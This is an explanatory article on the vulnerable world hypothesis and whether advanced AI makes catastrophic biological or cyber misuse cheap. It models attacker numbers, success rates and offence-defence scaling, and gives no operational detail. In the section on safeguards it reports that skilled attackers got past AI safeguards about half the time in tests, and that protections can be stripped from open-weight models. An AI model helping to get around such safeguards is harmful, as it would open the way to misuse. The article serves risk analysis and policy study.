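# Does advanced AI make catastrophic misuse cheap? The vulnerable world hypothesis and the balance between attack and defence

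## What is a “black ball” technology?

The vulnerable world hypothesis says, roughly, that some future invention will make it so easy or so tempting to wreck civilisation that somebody will do it, unless the world first learns to police and govern itself in ways it never has. Earlier writers had come close to the idea, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom named it, defined it and divided it into types in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper in the journal *Global Policy*. His main examples come from nuclear weapons, biotechnology and climate change. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now a candidate too, because software that can find flaws in computer systems or explain laboratory biology can do so for someone who means harm, unless something stops it.

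### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial. Others have been various shades of grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because he sees little sign that anyone was being careful. He adds that we cannot put a ball back in the urn, meaning that we cannot un-invent a technology.

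A black-ball technology is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. European ocean-going ships and the weapons they carried may have been a black-ball event for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, but they don't meet this definition because the societies that invented them survived. Bostrom's use of "technology" includes scientific ideas, organisational techniques and ideologies as well as machines, so software counts too.

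Bostrom illustrates a black ball with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from nuclear reactions as “moonshine”. Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, and while walking he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later established that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass, a scenario he calls “easy nukes”.

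Szilard could ask his colleagues to stop publishing, but he would persuade few of them without giving a reason, and giving the reason would spread the secret. A bright student would eventually work it out anyway. If the US government closed every physics department, the expelled physicists would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. Scientists abroad would make the discovery independently. The authorities could try to control the ingredients, but glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. While they were still confiscating these materials, cities would be destroyed by nihilists, extortionists, people with a grievance, or people curious to see what would happen. In Bostrom's optimistic version, civilisation survives without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance, perhaps with summary execution for anyone who hoards the forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions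 fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until no one is left who can put a bomb together.

In the real world, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group or other non-state actor is believed ever to have had one. The two histories differ because of a fact of physics that nobody chose or knew in advance. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) compares the Manhattan Project, which cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, with the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion, which would cost around $50,000 as wholesale electricity. The cost of energy therefore doesn't explain why bombs are scarce. The protection came largely from the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, and a discovery that removed this bottleneck would have removed most of the protection. For any dangerous technology, it is useful to ask which step is hard and whether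 something could make it easy.

### The hypothesis, stated exactly

The urn is a metaphor, and “destroys” is imprecise. Bostrom's precise version is that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilisation “extremely likely”, unless civilisation “sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition”.

The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for the world order as it now stands, and it has three features.

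- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way of solving coordination problems between states, least of all when vital security interests are at stake.
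- **Diverse motivations.** A large population of actors has the ordinary human spread of motives. Many of them pursue money, power or comfort, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom therefore uses “semi-anarchic” to describe both the lack of a world government and states' incomplete control over what individuals do. Every state tries to prevent murder and none fully succeeds, but civilisation survives because one murderer can do only limited damage.

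Devastation has a number attached. An event counts if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP lasting over a decade. At today's population the first figure means more than a billion deaths. As a share of humanity it is over twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. As for the economic measure, the Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15% or less, and most of the loss was gone within a few years. The bar is very high, then, though still well short of extinction. Bostrom sets it there on purpose. He wants to know what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic policing and world governance, and a catastrophe can do that without killing everyone. (He also mentions a stricter variant, about extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and sets it aside.)

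People who retell the hypothesis tend to drop two of its conditions. The first is that the technology must make devastation “extremely likely”. A technology that makes terrorism somewhat deadlier, or raises the odds of a disaster from tiny to small, may be a very good reason for alarm without being a black ball. The second is the “unless” clause. The danger holds only while the default condition lasts, so a society could draw a black ball and survive by changing how it polices and governs itself. Bostrom says explicitly that the hypothesis does not imply doom. What those changes would involve, and whether they would be worth the drawbacks, are separate questions.

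Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, either. He calls this "an open question" and says only that it would be unreasonable, on present evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen approves, because a question can be worth asking before anyone can answer it. He sketches a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which it is extremely unlikely that anyone will attain capabilities that make civilisation's end near-inevitable, even if the default condition persists. He sees a continuum of positions between the two. He also warns against trusting a sense of what is plausible. For example, Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the US armed forces at the end of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry, yet he said, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off.

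### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the ways a world can be vulnerable into four types, according to who does the damage and why.

"Easy nukes" is the model for a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. In that scenario, no single bomber could bring down civilisation, but hundreds of people acting independently could if each destroyed a city. A technology that is harder to use can still qualify if a single use does far more damage.

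In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom's example is a “safe first strike”. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because neither could expect to find and sink all the other's missile submarines. Strategists widely credit this with stabilising the Cold War. If a technology had made submarines easy to track, and missile launches had also been very hard to detect, whoever struck first would have been left relatively unharmed, and each side would have had reason to strike first in a crisis. Bostrom also includes an AI race in this type, in which a developer must launch a superintelligent system before it is safe or lose its lead to a more reckless rival.

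In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage is devastating even if none of them is powerful. Bostrom's example is a worse version of global warming, in which the climate turned out to be several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases and the world faced a rise of 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of 3. People would still have had the same everyday reasons to burn fuel.

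In the remaining type, Type-0, a technology carries a hidden risk and its discoverers devastate civilisation by accident. A clear example from Bostrom is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts ordinary matter into “strange matter” and destroys the planet. Physicists consider the chance of this negligible, but the risk deserves attention because experts do miscalculate. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test of 1954 whose designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. Bostrom traces the error to a form of lithium that they had assumed would not contribute to the reaction. The Manhattan Project's scientists had studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and a mistake of that size on that question would have killed everyone.

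The types differ most sharply in motive. Type-2 vulnerabilities depend on motives that nearly everyone has, such as the desire for safety or money. If only one leader in a million would ever launch a first strike, it would be less alarming that a handful of leaders had the means. Type-1 vulnerabilities depend on motives that hardly anyone has, and they become dangerous when so many people have the means that even a very rare motive will be found among them. Deterrence does little against Type-1 vulnerabilities because someone willing to die for the attack will not be put off by the certainty of getting caught.

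### Vulnerabilities open and close

In the “easy nukes” scenario, the world becomes vulnerable when somebody discovers an easy way to cause nuclear explosions. The vulnerability ends if a later technology makes it reasonably affordable to keep those explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or if society loses the ability to cause them. Technological regress might not remove that ability, because ready-made bombs could outlast the industry that built them. If no protective technology is possible and society never loses that ability, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

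The same discovery could be a black ball in one decade and a grey one in another, because its effects depend on the state of the world as well as the laws of nature. Nielsen says he first thought the existence of cheap recipes for ruin depended only on physics and the technology of the day, but then changed his mind. For instance, whether a given pathogen starts a pandemic depends a good deal on people's existing immunity.

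Bostrom notes that delaying a dangerous capability by even a month could matter if the capability adds significant risk every month until effective defences are in place. He doubts that the world could safely wait until a vulnerability became apparent before acting, since there might be only days or hours of warning and new institutions take years to build.

### The AI terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A training process adjusts these numbers automatically, using large amounts of data. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines "frontier AI" more broadly, to include the agents and robots that developers build on such models. An ability that only the best models have today may soon be common.

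An AI agent is a system that can plan and carry out a task of many steps, using tools and interacting with its surroundings, with relatively little human intervention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, singles out one difference from earlier generative AI, which is that agents can act and directly affect the systems they connect to. This matters a lot for misuse, because an agent can do part of the task for a user whose lack of skill may be the real obstacle, whereas a chatbot can only explain how to do it.

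The developer of a closed model runs it on computers it controls, so it can refuse requests, keep records or cut off an account. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Researchers and businesses gain a lot from that freedom, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that it also makes it easier for malicious users to strip out the protections, and that nobody can recall the weights after release. Releasing weights is about as close as AI comes to drawing Bostrom's ball that will not go back into the urn. Casper and colleagues put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. If that gap holds, keeping a dangerous ability in a closed model delays its arrival in open-weight models by about a year at most.

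Safeguards are the training, filters and access rules meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. A developer can leave hazardous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, screen inputs and outputs, and monitor for suspicious use. Developers combine these layers in the hope that one catches what another misses. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this layering and reports that, in tests, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. An open-weight model loses the layers that depend on the developer's own servers. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering the training data is the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

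### What would make AI a Type-1 vulnerability

Of the four types, Type-1 concerns misuse that takes few resources, and AI would have to meet three conditions to qualify. First, each attack must do enough harm, alone or combined with many others, to kill 15% of humanity or halve world output for a decade. Ordinary hacking does not meet this condition. Bostrom observes that hackers have already crippled city services for ransom and that others attack out of ideology or curiosity, much the same motives he imagines in his “easy nukes” scenario. But the attacks he had in view in 2019 were far less destructive than nuclear weapons.

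Enough of the people who are willing to attack must also be able to. An AI system that only makes experts faster adds few people who are both willing and able, whereas one that lets a novice do an expert's work might add a great many.

For a technology to be a black ball, the defences against it must also arrive too late. If software makers fix their flaws before attackers exploit them, or health authorities can contain a new pathogen before it spreads, they close the vulnerability before anyone has used it to devastating effect. AI may speed up that defensive work as well, so showing that attackers are getting better tools is not enough to show that AI is a black ball.

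## How easy and how destructive must an attack be?

For a Type-1 vulnerability, the easier an attack is, the less harm each one has to do. Bostrom illustrates this with two scenarios that require the same effort from the attackers.

In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people work for a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes. Bostrom thinks this might not quite amount to a civilisational vulnerability. A well-funded terrorist organisation would be much more dangerous than it is today, but the great majority of cities might well escape. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same effort produces a biological agent that can kill billions when released at a single point. The world is vulnerable in this scenario, and Bostrom expects civilisation to fall within a few years.

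In a world of 8 billion people, Bostrom's threshold of 15% means 1.2 billion deaths. If each small bomb killed 100,000 people, reaching that threshold would take about 12,000 bombs and 60,000 people willing to spend a year building them, whereas bio-doom would take five people.

A Type-1 vulnerability exists if it is extremely easy to do a moderate amount of harm, or moderately easy to do an extreme amount. In the first case, a catastrophe would take many separate attackers. Bostrom expects them to come from the apocalyptic residual. He adds that the first attack would draw much more attention to the idea, so one success could prompt others.

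### Four factors

The same reasoning fits in a short formula:

expected harm per year = N × p × s × h

N is the number of people able to mount an attack, p is the share of them who try in a given year, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm done by each success. Suppose that one person in a million would like to bring civilisation down. The figure is only an illustration, but it gives 8,000 people worldwide. If a tenth of humanity has the means, and means and motive are unrelated, about 800 people have both. If each of them tries once a year, there are 800 attempts. (If each tries once in ten years there are only 80, which is why p has to be a yearly rate and not a headcount of people with bad intentions.)

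Here is what those 800 attempts would have to achieve to kill 1.2 billion people in one year.

| Deaths per successful attack | Successes needed | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12,000 | Out of reach with 800 attempts |
| 3 million | 400 | 50% |
| 150 million | 8 | 1% |
| 1.2 billion | 1 | About 0.1% |

Expected harm is an average, so it can hide the probability of a single devastating event, which is what the vulnerable world hypothesis is about. A technology that reliably kills 1.2 million people every year causes the same expected deaths as one with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 1.2 billion. But the first never produces a single devastating event, while the second has nearly a 10% chance of producing one within a century, which is still well short of Bostrom's "extremely likely".

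For the most destructive attacks, the useful quantity is the chance of at least one success over time. Sotos (2017) modelled this in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, originally to estimate how long civilisations elsewhere in the galaxy might last. He assumes that E actors each have the means to end civilisation and that each has the same small chance P of using it in any year. The chance that civilisation survives y years is (1 − P) raised to the power E × y, and the median survival time is about 0.7 divided by E × P. In terms of the formula above, he assumes that every attempt succeeds and that a single success ends civilisation.

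Sotos puts E at about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how high biotechnology might push it, he counted the names on scientific papers about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million, almost 180,000 of them on five or more papers. If a new technique gave 10,000 people the means to end civilisation, and each had a 1-in-10-million chance of using it in a given year, the risk of civilisation ending would reach 1% in about ten years. If a million people had the means, each person's yearly chance of using it would have to be below one in a billion to hold the risk to 1% over a decade, which Sotos calls "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature".

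These results depend entirely on the inputs. Nobody has found the technique that Sotos imagines, and the authorship count only indicates how many people might be able to use it if somebody did. P is a guess. But the model does show how sensitive survival is to the number of capable people. If the median survival time is 600 years with a constant E, it falls to about 190 years when E grows by 1% a year.

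### Who the attacker is likely to be

Most real attacks take several steps, and an attacker must complete all of them. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modelled a biological attack as a chain of steps, with a few powerful actors and a great many weak ones. They found that the most likely culprit is a powerful actor, but that weak actors can quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of necessary steps falls.

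As a simplified example, suppose a strong actor has a 90% chance of success at each step of an attack, a weak actor has a 50% chance, and there are a hundred weak actors for every strong one. If the attack takes ten steps, the strong actor succeeds 35% of the time and each weak actor about 0.1% of the time, so the strong actor accounts for more than three times as many expected successes as the hundred weak ones combined. If it takes only two steps, the chances are 81% and 25%, and the weak actors together account for about thirty times as many expected successes as the strong one. An AI system that took over most of the steps could cause this shift without making the strong actor much more dangerous.

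States and organised groups matter as well as amateurs. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* cites an article by Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They complain that work on AI and biology concentrates on a lone terrorist with a virus and leaves states and organised groups "dangerously under-examined". But the lone attacker is still the right test of whether AI makes catastrophe easy to cause, because states already had the means to cause one.

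### What AI can change

AI could in principle raise all four factors. It raises N if it gives people skills they lack, although they may still need money and equipment. It raises s if it helps attackers correct mistakes, plan or avoid detection, but defenders can also use it to lower s. It raises h if it finds more destructive methods or lets one attack reach more victims. Because the factors multiply, doubling three of them makes the expected harm eight times as large.

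The motive factor, p, depends partly on the other factors, so software can affect it indirectly. Someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. Righetti (2025) makes this point in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, and includes the effect in his estimates. His model covers individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. Its six factors are essentially the four above, with success split into laboratory work, practical operations and whether the outbreak takes hold.

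Righetti considers what would happen if AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza in a laboratory trial, and helped to produce attack plans that expert judges found satisfactory. He estimates that the number of people able to carry out such an attack would rise from about 89,000 to 981,000. Without further precautions, the chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% a year to about 1%. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, or to 50,000 if AI also helped to find new viruses.

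Righetti's 1% estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 0.15% to about 13%. Six specialists and five "superforecasters", people with outstanding prediction records, reviewed the model and gave a somewhat lower central estimate of 0.6%. Whether AI has come close to passing the two tests is a separate question that depends on laboratory evidence.

Even if it had, Righetti's figures would not make this a black ball. His central estimate for an epidemic that takes hold is 2.5 million deaths, and the top of his range is 10 million, less than a hundredth of the 1.2 billion that Bostrom's threshold requires. Righetti still values the extra expected deaths at around $100 billion a year, enough to meet OpenAI's own definition of "severe harm". A developer could therefore have good reason to tightly restrict a model long before it made the world vulnerable in Bostrom's sense.

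### Do skill and malice go together?

The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) argued in his *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* that knowledge alone would be enough to cause mass destruction with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. These technologies would not require the rare materials and closely guarded information that nuclear weapons had required, or the large-scale facilities that chemical and biological weapons had tended to require. Self-replication would also multiply the damage. Joy feared that this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" would empower "extreme individuals".

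Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and so sells the kind of system he is worried about, builds on Joy's warning in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He suggests that the ability to cause mass death and the desire to do it may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague is probably highly educated and disciplined, and has a promising career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill at random usually lacks the skill and patience. AI could break this correlation by giving the loner the abilities of a trained virologist.

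The claim matters because multiplying averages gives the wrong answer when ability and motive are related. Suppose a million experts each have a one-in-ten-million chance of trying in a given year, and a 50% chance of success if they try. They produce one success every twenty years on average. Adding a billion novices, each with a one-in-a-million chance of trying and no chance of success, doesn't change that rate. If AI then gives the novices a 1% chance of success, their 1,000 attempts a year produce ten successes, even though no one has become more malicious and 99% of the novices' attempts still fail.

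Amodei's own examples include exceptions to the proposed negative correlation between skill and motive. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. The FBI suspected Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, of the 2001 anthrax attacks. The cult Aum Shinrikyo obtained sarin nerve gas and killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Amodei replies that these cases became famous because they were so unusual. That is fair, but a few famous cases are not enough to establish how common the motive is among people with less skill.

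Righetti, by contrast, assumes that about 0.3 in every million people with a laboratory biology doctorate would try to make a virus as a weapon in a given year, compared with 0.03 in a million science graduates and 0.01 in a million others. Most specialists and forecasters in his survey also thought the doctorate-holders more likely to try. On this view, people with the skill know that the option exists and have a better chance of making it work, so they are more likely to attempt this particular crime even if they are no more violent in general.

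That makes Amodei's negative correlation positive, but the danger remains. If novices hold back mainly because they expect to fail, some will attempt attacks once AI improves their chances. Righetti doubles the rate of attempts for both less-trained groups in his AI scenario. About 20 million science graduates have the necessary money, compared with 150,000 people with biology doctorates. In his baseline, the doctorate-holders account for most of the yearly chance of an attack, but the same calculation with his AI-scenario figures puts the science graduates well ahead. Amodei's argument therefore needs only a large pool of novices whose rate of attempts is not vanishingly small, which is easier to defend than a negative correlation.

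Righetti found about two comparable cases among science graduates in thirty years, or one case a year for every 100 million people. At that rate, 800 million capable people would make eight attempts a year, rather than the 800 in the one-in-a-million illustration. But public records may miss most attempts. They show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, roughly one every three years, whereas some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually had such intentions. If the estimated rate of attempts were too low by the same factor, the expected harm would be more than thirty times greater.

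The historical record doesn't settle how many people would attempt a catastrophic attack either, because few have ever had the ability. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bioterrorism is rare mostly because of technological limits, and that many people and groups would be motivated if the means were widely available. But Righetti reports that Al-Qaeda and ISIS steered their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person, perhaps because a contagious disease would also kill their own supporters. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, and a bomb is a simpler way to get it.

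Amodei says the best objection to his view is that the people a model could most help to carry out a biological attack might never use it, an objection he has rarely seen anyone raise. A pathogen might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and does not fit the military fantasies of many violent people. The work would also take months, even with an AI system explaining every stage, and most disturbed people may not have the patience.

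The need for patience does seem to be a serious barrier. The median specialist in Righetti's survey gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of laboratory success after three months of effort, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. After allowing for how few people would persist that long, 85% of the expected successes came from those who put in at least six months. AI would therefore have to make the work much shorter, not just more reliable, before an impulsive attacker could succeed. Amodei answers that ideological terrorists do plan for long periods, as the September 11 hijackers did, and that motives can change without warning. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he thinks the risk over several years and millions of people is serious. His argument seems right if a single attack can kill millions, since one patient attacker is enough, but it is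 much less persuasive for attacks that would devastate civilisation only if thousands of people carried them out.

### How many NotPetyas?

Cyberattacks have so far belonged to that second group. Amodei ranks them below biological attacks because they are much less likely to kill people and because he has more hope that defence can keep up. But Bostrom's threshold also covers economic losses, which cyberattacks clearly cause.

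World output is about $120 trillion a year, so halving it means losing $60 trillion a year. NotPetya, destructive software that Russian military intelligence released against Ukraine in 2017 and that spread to companies around the world, did roughly $10 billion of damage by the usual estimate. Halving world output would therefore take 6,000 attacks of that size a year, or about 16 a day. The threshold also requires the loss to last for more than a decade, so the 800 people in the earlier example would each have to launch seven or eight NotPetyas a year for over ten years.

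Fewer attacks would be needed if each did more damage: 600 a year at $100 billion each, or 60 a year at $1 trillion each, which is still more than one a week. If world output is higher than $120 trillion, every extra $2 trillion would require another 100 attacks the size of NotPetya.

This gives only a sense of scale, because damage and lost output are different things. A company that replaces 10,000 ruined computers has suffered a loss, but the manufacture of the new ones counts towards GDP. A factory that stops for a week may catch up on its orders the following month. Adding up damage bills can therefore exaggerate the fall in output.

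Many organisations run the same software, so one flaw or bad update can hit them all at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers at airlines, banks and hospitals across the world, though no attacker was involved. Sotos notes in passing that designed software is probably less diverse than living organisms, which would make machines comparatively easy to attack with malware on a large scale. A worm, which is malware that copies itself from machine to machine, can turn one intrusion into thousands.

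Failures also spread between industries. A shop with working tills cannot sell much if the payment network is down, and almost nothing works for long without electricity. If an attack stopped power and payments together, the loss could be far larger than the combined loss from two separate attacks, because each outage would make the other harder to repair. Sotos argues that a technology could end a civilisation without being very lethal in itself, if a densely populated world relied on the infrastructure it disrupted. People would die from the loss of services such as heating, clean water and medical care. WannaCry, a worm that locked computers and demanded payment in 2017, forced British hospitals to cancel appointments and turn some patients away. Attacks on software can therefore lead to physical harm, but an attack would have to cut off essential services across much of the world for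 a long time to kill close to a billion people.

Victims keep repairing the damage, so attackers must keep attacking to sustain it. Suppose that one very severe attack stops 5% of the world economy for two weeks. It would cost about $230 billion, some 23 times as much as NotPetya. To hold world output at half, attackers would need ten such attacks in effect at all times, each hitting a different part of the economy. Replacing all ten every two weeks would take 260 attacks a year. Attackers would also find fewer easy targets over time, because victims would be fixing the flaws, disconnecting machines and going back to paper. If victims needed a year to recover, ten attacks a year would be enough. Recovery time therefore matters as much as the initial damage, and an attack that destroyed equipment that takes a long time to replace would be far more dangerous than one that only erased files.

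Predictions of cyber catastrophe have a poor record. In a Computer Weekly interview (*Ciaran Martin*, 2025), the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says there was "a lot of hype in the past" about ever greater catastrophes. He thinks the hype was accidentally a bit infantilising, since people told that a threat is enormous may conclude that only the government can deal with it. He gives three reasons why cyberspace has seen plenty of harm without catastrophe. Systems on which human safety depends, such as air traffic control, tend to have fail-safes. The most dangerous capabilities have stayed with the most capable actors, who usually have some sense of the risks of escalation. Code that is useful for attack is normally useful for defence too.

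Martin believes that AI calls at least the second and third of these into question. He dismisses talk of "big red buttons" that can bring down planes, and he is optimistic that defenders will gain from AI, but he also says that it makes it far easier to do "something quite disruptive and bad". He worries most about potent tools spreading to new actors. The absence of a catastrophe so far is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a period when the people with the best tools had reasons for restraint. But fail-safes should keep much of their value even if AI gives many reckless people the tools that only states used to have, because a manual override or a mechanical cut-off works the same way whoever is attacking.

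## What decides whether attack or defence gains as AI improves?

Whether a better tool for attackers makes the world more dangerous depends on how much the same technology helps defenders. The offence-defence balance, a concept from the study of international relations, is the relative ease of attacking and defending. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that when attack is relatively easy, states feel more threatened by one another and have more reason to strike first, even if they only want to be safe. Technology can shift the balance either way. Machine guns and barbed wire had shifted it towards defence by 1914. Europe's governments did not foresee years of trench warfare, and a common explanation is that they had not noticed this shift. Writers on computer security later borrowed the term, and many assume that attackers have the advantage.

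### Several balances

Jervis considered both how far spending on attack goes against spending on defence and how much a side gains by moving first. Most later work measures spending. Sean Lynn-Jones, a scholar of international security, expressed it as a ratio. If a state must spend $3 million to defeat an opponent that has spent $1 million on defence, the balance is 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* uses almost the same ratio but ties it to the forces that the defender has actually deployed. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) shows why this change matters. Lynn-Jones's definition implies that if $3 million is just enough to beat $1 million, then $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million, whereas Glaser and Kaufmann's lets the ratio change as the defender spends more.

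Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, includes other measures that have little to do with spending, such as the damage that attacks do, the influence that a small state gains by threatening a large one's computers, and even the nuisance of remembering thirty passwords. Different measures can give conflicting results. If companies spend far more on security than criminals spend on hacking, attack looks cheap, but that spending may be keeping the damage down. The cost figures are also poor. Lohn and his colleagues had earlier found estimates for offensive operations that differed by a factor of a million. He concludes that defining a single balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable, and that it is more useful to ask whether AI will shift the advantage towards attack or defence.

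Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, also rejects general claims about whether cyberspace favours attack or defence. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) defines the balance as the benefit of attacking minus its cost, relative to the benefit of defending minus its cost. These benefits and costs depend on who is attacking whom, and for what purpose. Her main example is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium centrifuges. Breaking into a network is often cheap, but the attackers also had to know how Iranian engineers ran the machines, which engineers tend to teach each other without writing it down. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. But both sides cared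 so much about the programme that they would have thought the money well spent, so a determined attacker may go ahead even when an attack costs more than the damage it does.

A greater advantage for offence does not always make states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has a moderate one, because they pay for large arsenals and still fight large wars. When offence has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. This result depends on deterrence, so it is little reassurance about attackers who do not mind being destroyed.

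The absolute cost of an attack matters most for a Type-1 vulnerability. Suppose that an attack and the defence against it each cost $10 million, and AI cuts both to $10,000. The ratio is still 1:1, but far more people can now afford the attack, and every potential victim needs the defence. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) accordingly treats society as a whole as the defender, instead of comparing two rivals.

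### When both sides do more

A technology can create a new kind of conflict, as computers did, or change an old one, as the machine gun did. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that it can also let both sides do more of what they already do, a possibility that has been studied less. In their analysis, a tool that makes everyone ten times better at finding software flaws has the same effect as both sides investing ten times as much.

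Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a wall along a border. Half a wall gives little protection because invaders can go round it, so the second half adds more protection than the first. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap when it invaded in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have fared better if both countries had had twice the resources.

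Garfinkel and Dafoe model an invasion along a front with ten points. At most one unit of troops can usefully fight at each point, and an attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to a single point, meets a tenth of a unit there, and gets 0.8 units through. If each side has two units, 1.2 get through. If each side has five, the defender has half a unit at every point, enough to stop a full unit, and nothing gets through. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

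They find the same pattern in the search for zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to anyone who could fix them. When each side has found only a few flaws, the two sets mostly differ, so more searching by both sides gives the attacker more flaws to use. But the number of flaws is finite, and a defender who finds nearly all of them leaves the attacker with almost none.

The pattern occurs whenever four conditions hold. First, a defender who fully covers a point can stop an attack there. Second, with enough investment, the defender can cover every point. Third, at some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a gap. Fourth, the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at any point.

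More investment on both sides does not always favour the defender in the end. Missile defence, for example, probably fails the condition about covering every point. Suppose that each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting its target and the defender fires two at every incoming missile. Then 4% get through, so 4 missiles land in an attack of 100 and 40 land in an attack of 1,000, even though the defender's arsenal has grown as fast as the attacker's. A large enough wall of interceptors might stop everything, but they would get in one another's way long before there were that many. Defensive drones could hover and take on several attackers in turn, so full coverage seems more achievable for them, though Garfinkel and Dafoe say this is far from certain.

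### A product with 100 flaws

In a simplified version of the zero-day model, with figures chosen for illustration, a product has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each independently find a share q of them. The defender has already fixed the flaws it found, so on average the attacker can use 100q(1 − q) of the 100q it found. If each side finds 10 flaws, they have on average only one in common, and the attacker can use the other nine.

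This assumes that every user installs every fix. If only 80% do, the average number open per user is 100q(1 − 0.8q).

| Share each side finds (q) | Open if everyone installs fixes | Average open if 80% of users do | Open for a user who never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 25 | 90 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 100 |

If everyone installs fixes, the number of flaws the attacker can use peaks when each side finds half of all flaws (q = 0.5), then falls to zero. If only 80% install them, the peak is higher, at about 31 flaws, and comes later, when each side finds about 63% of the flaws. Even if the defender finds every flaw, an average of 20 stay open.

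That average could mean that every user misses a fifth of the fixes, or that four in five users are safe and the rest have all 100 flaws. For someone who never installs fixes, better tools steadily increase the risk. The last column understates this risk, because attackers can often work out what a flaw was by comparing the software before and after the fix. They can then use the defender's discoveries as well as their own against anyone who has not updated.

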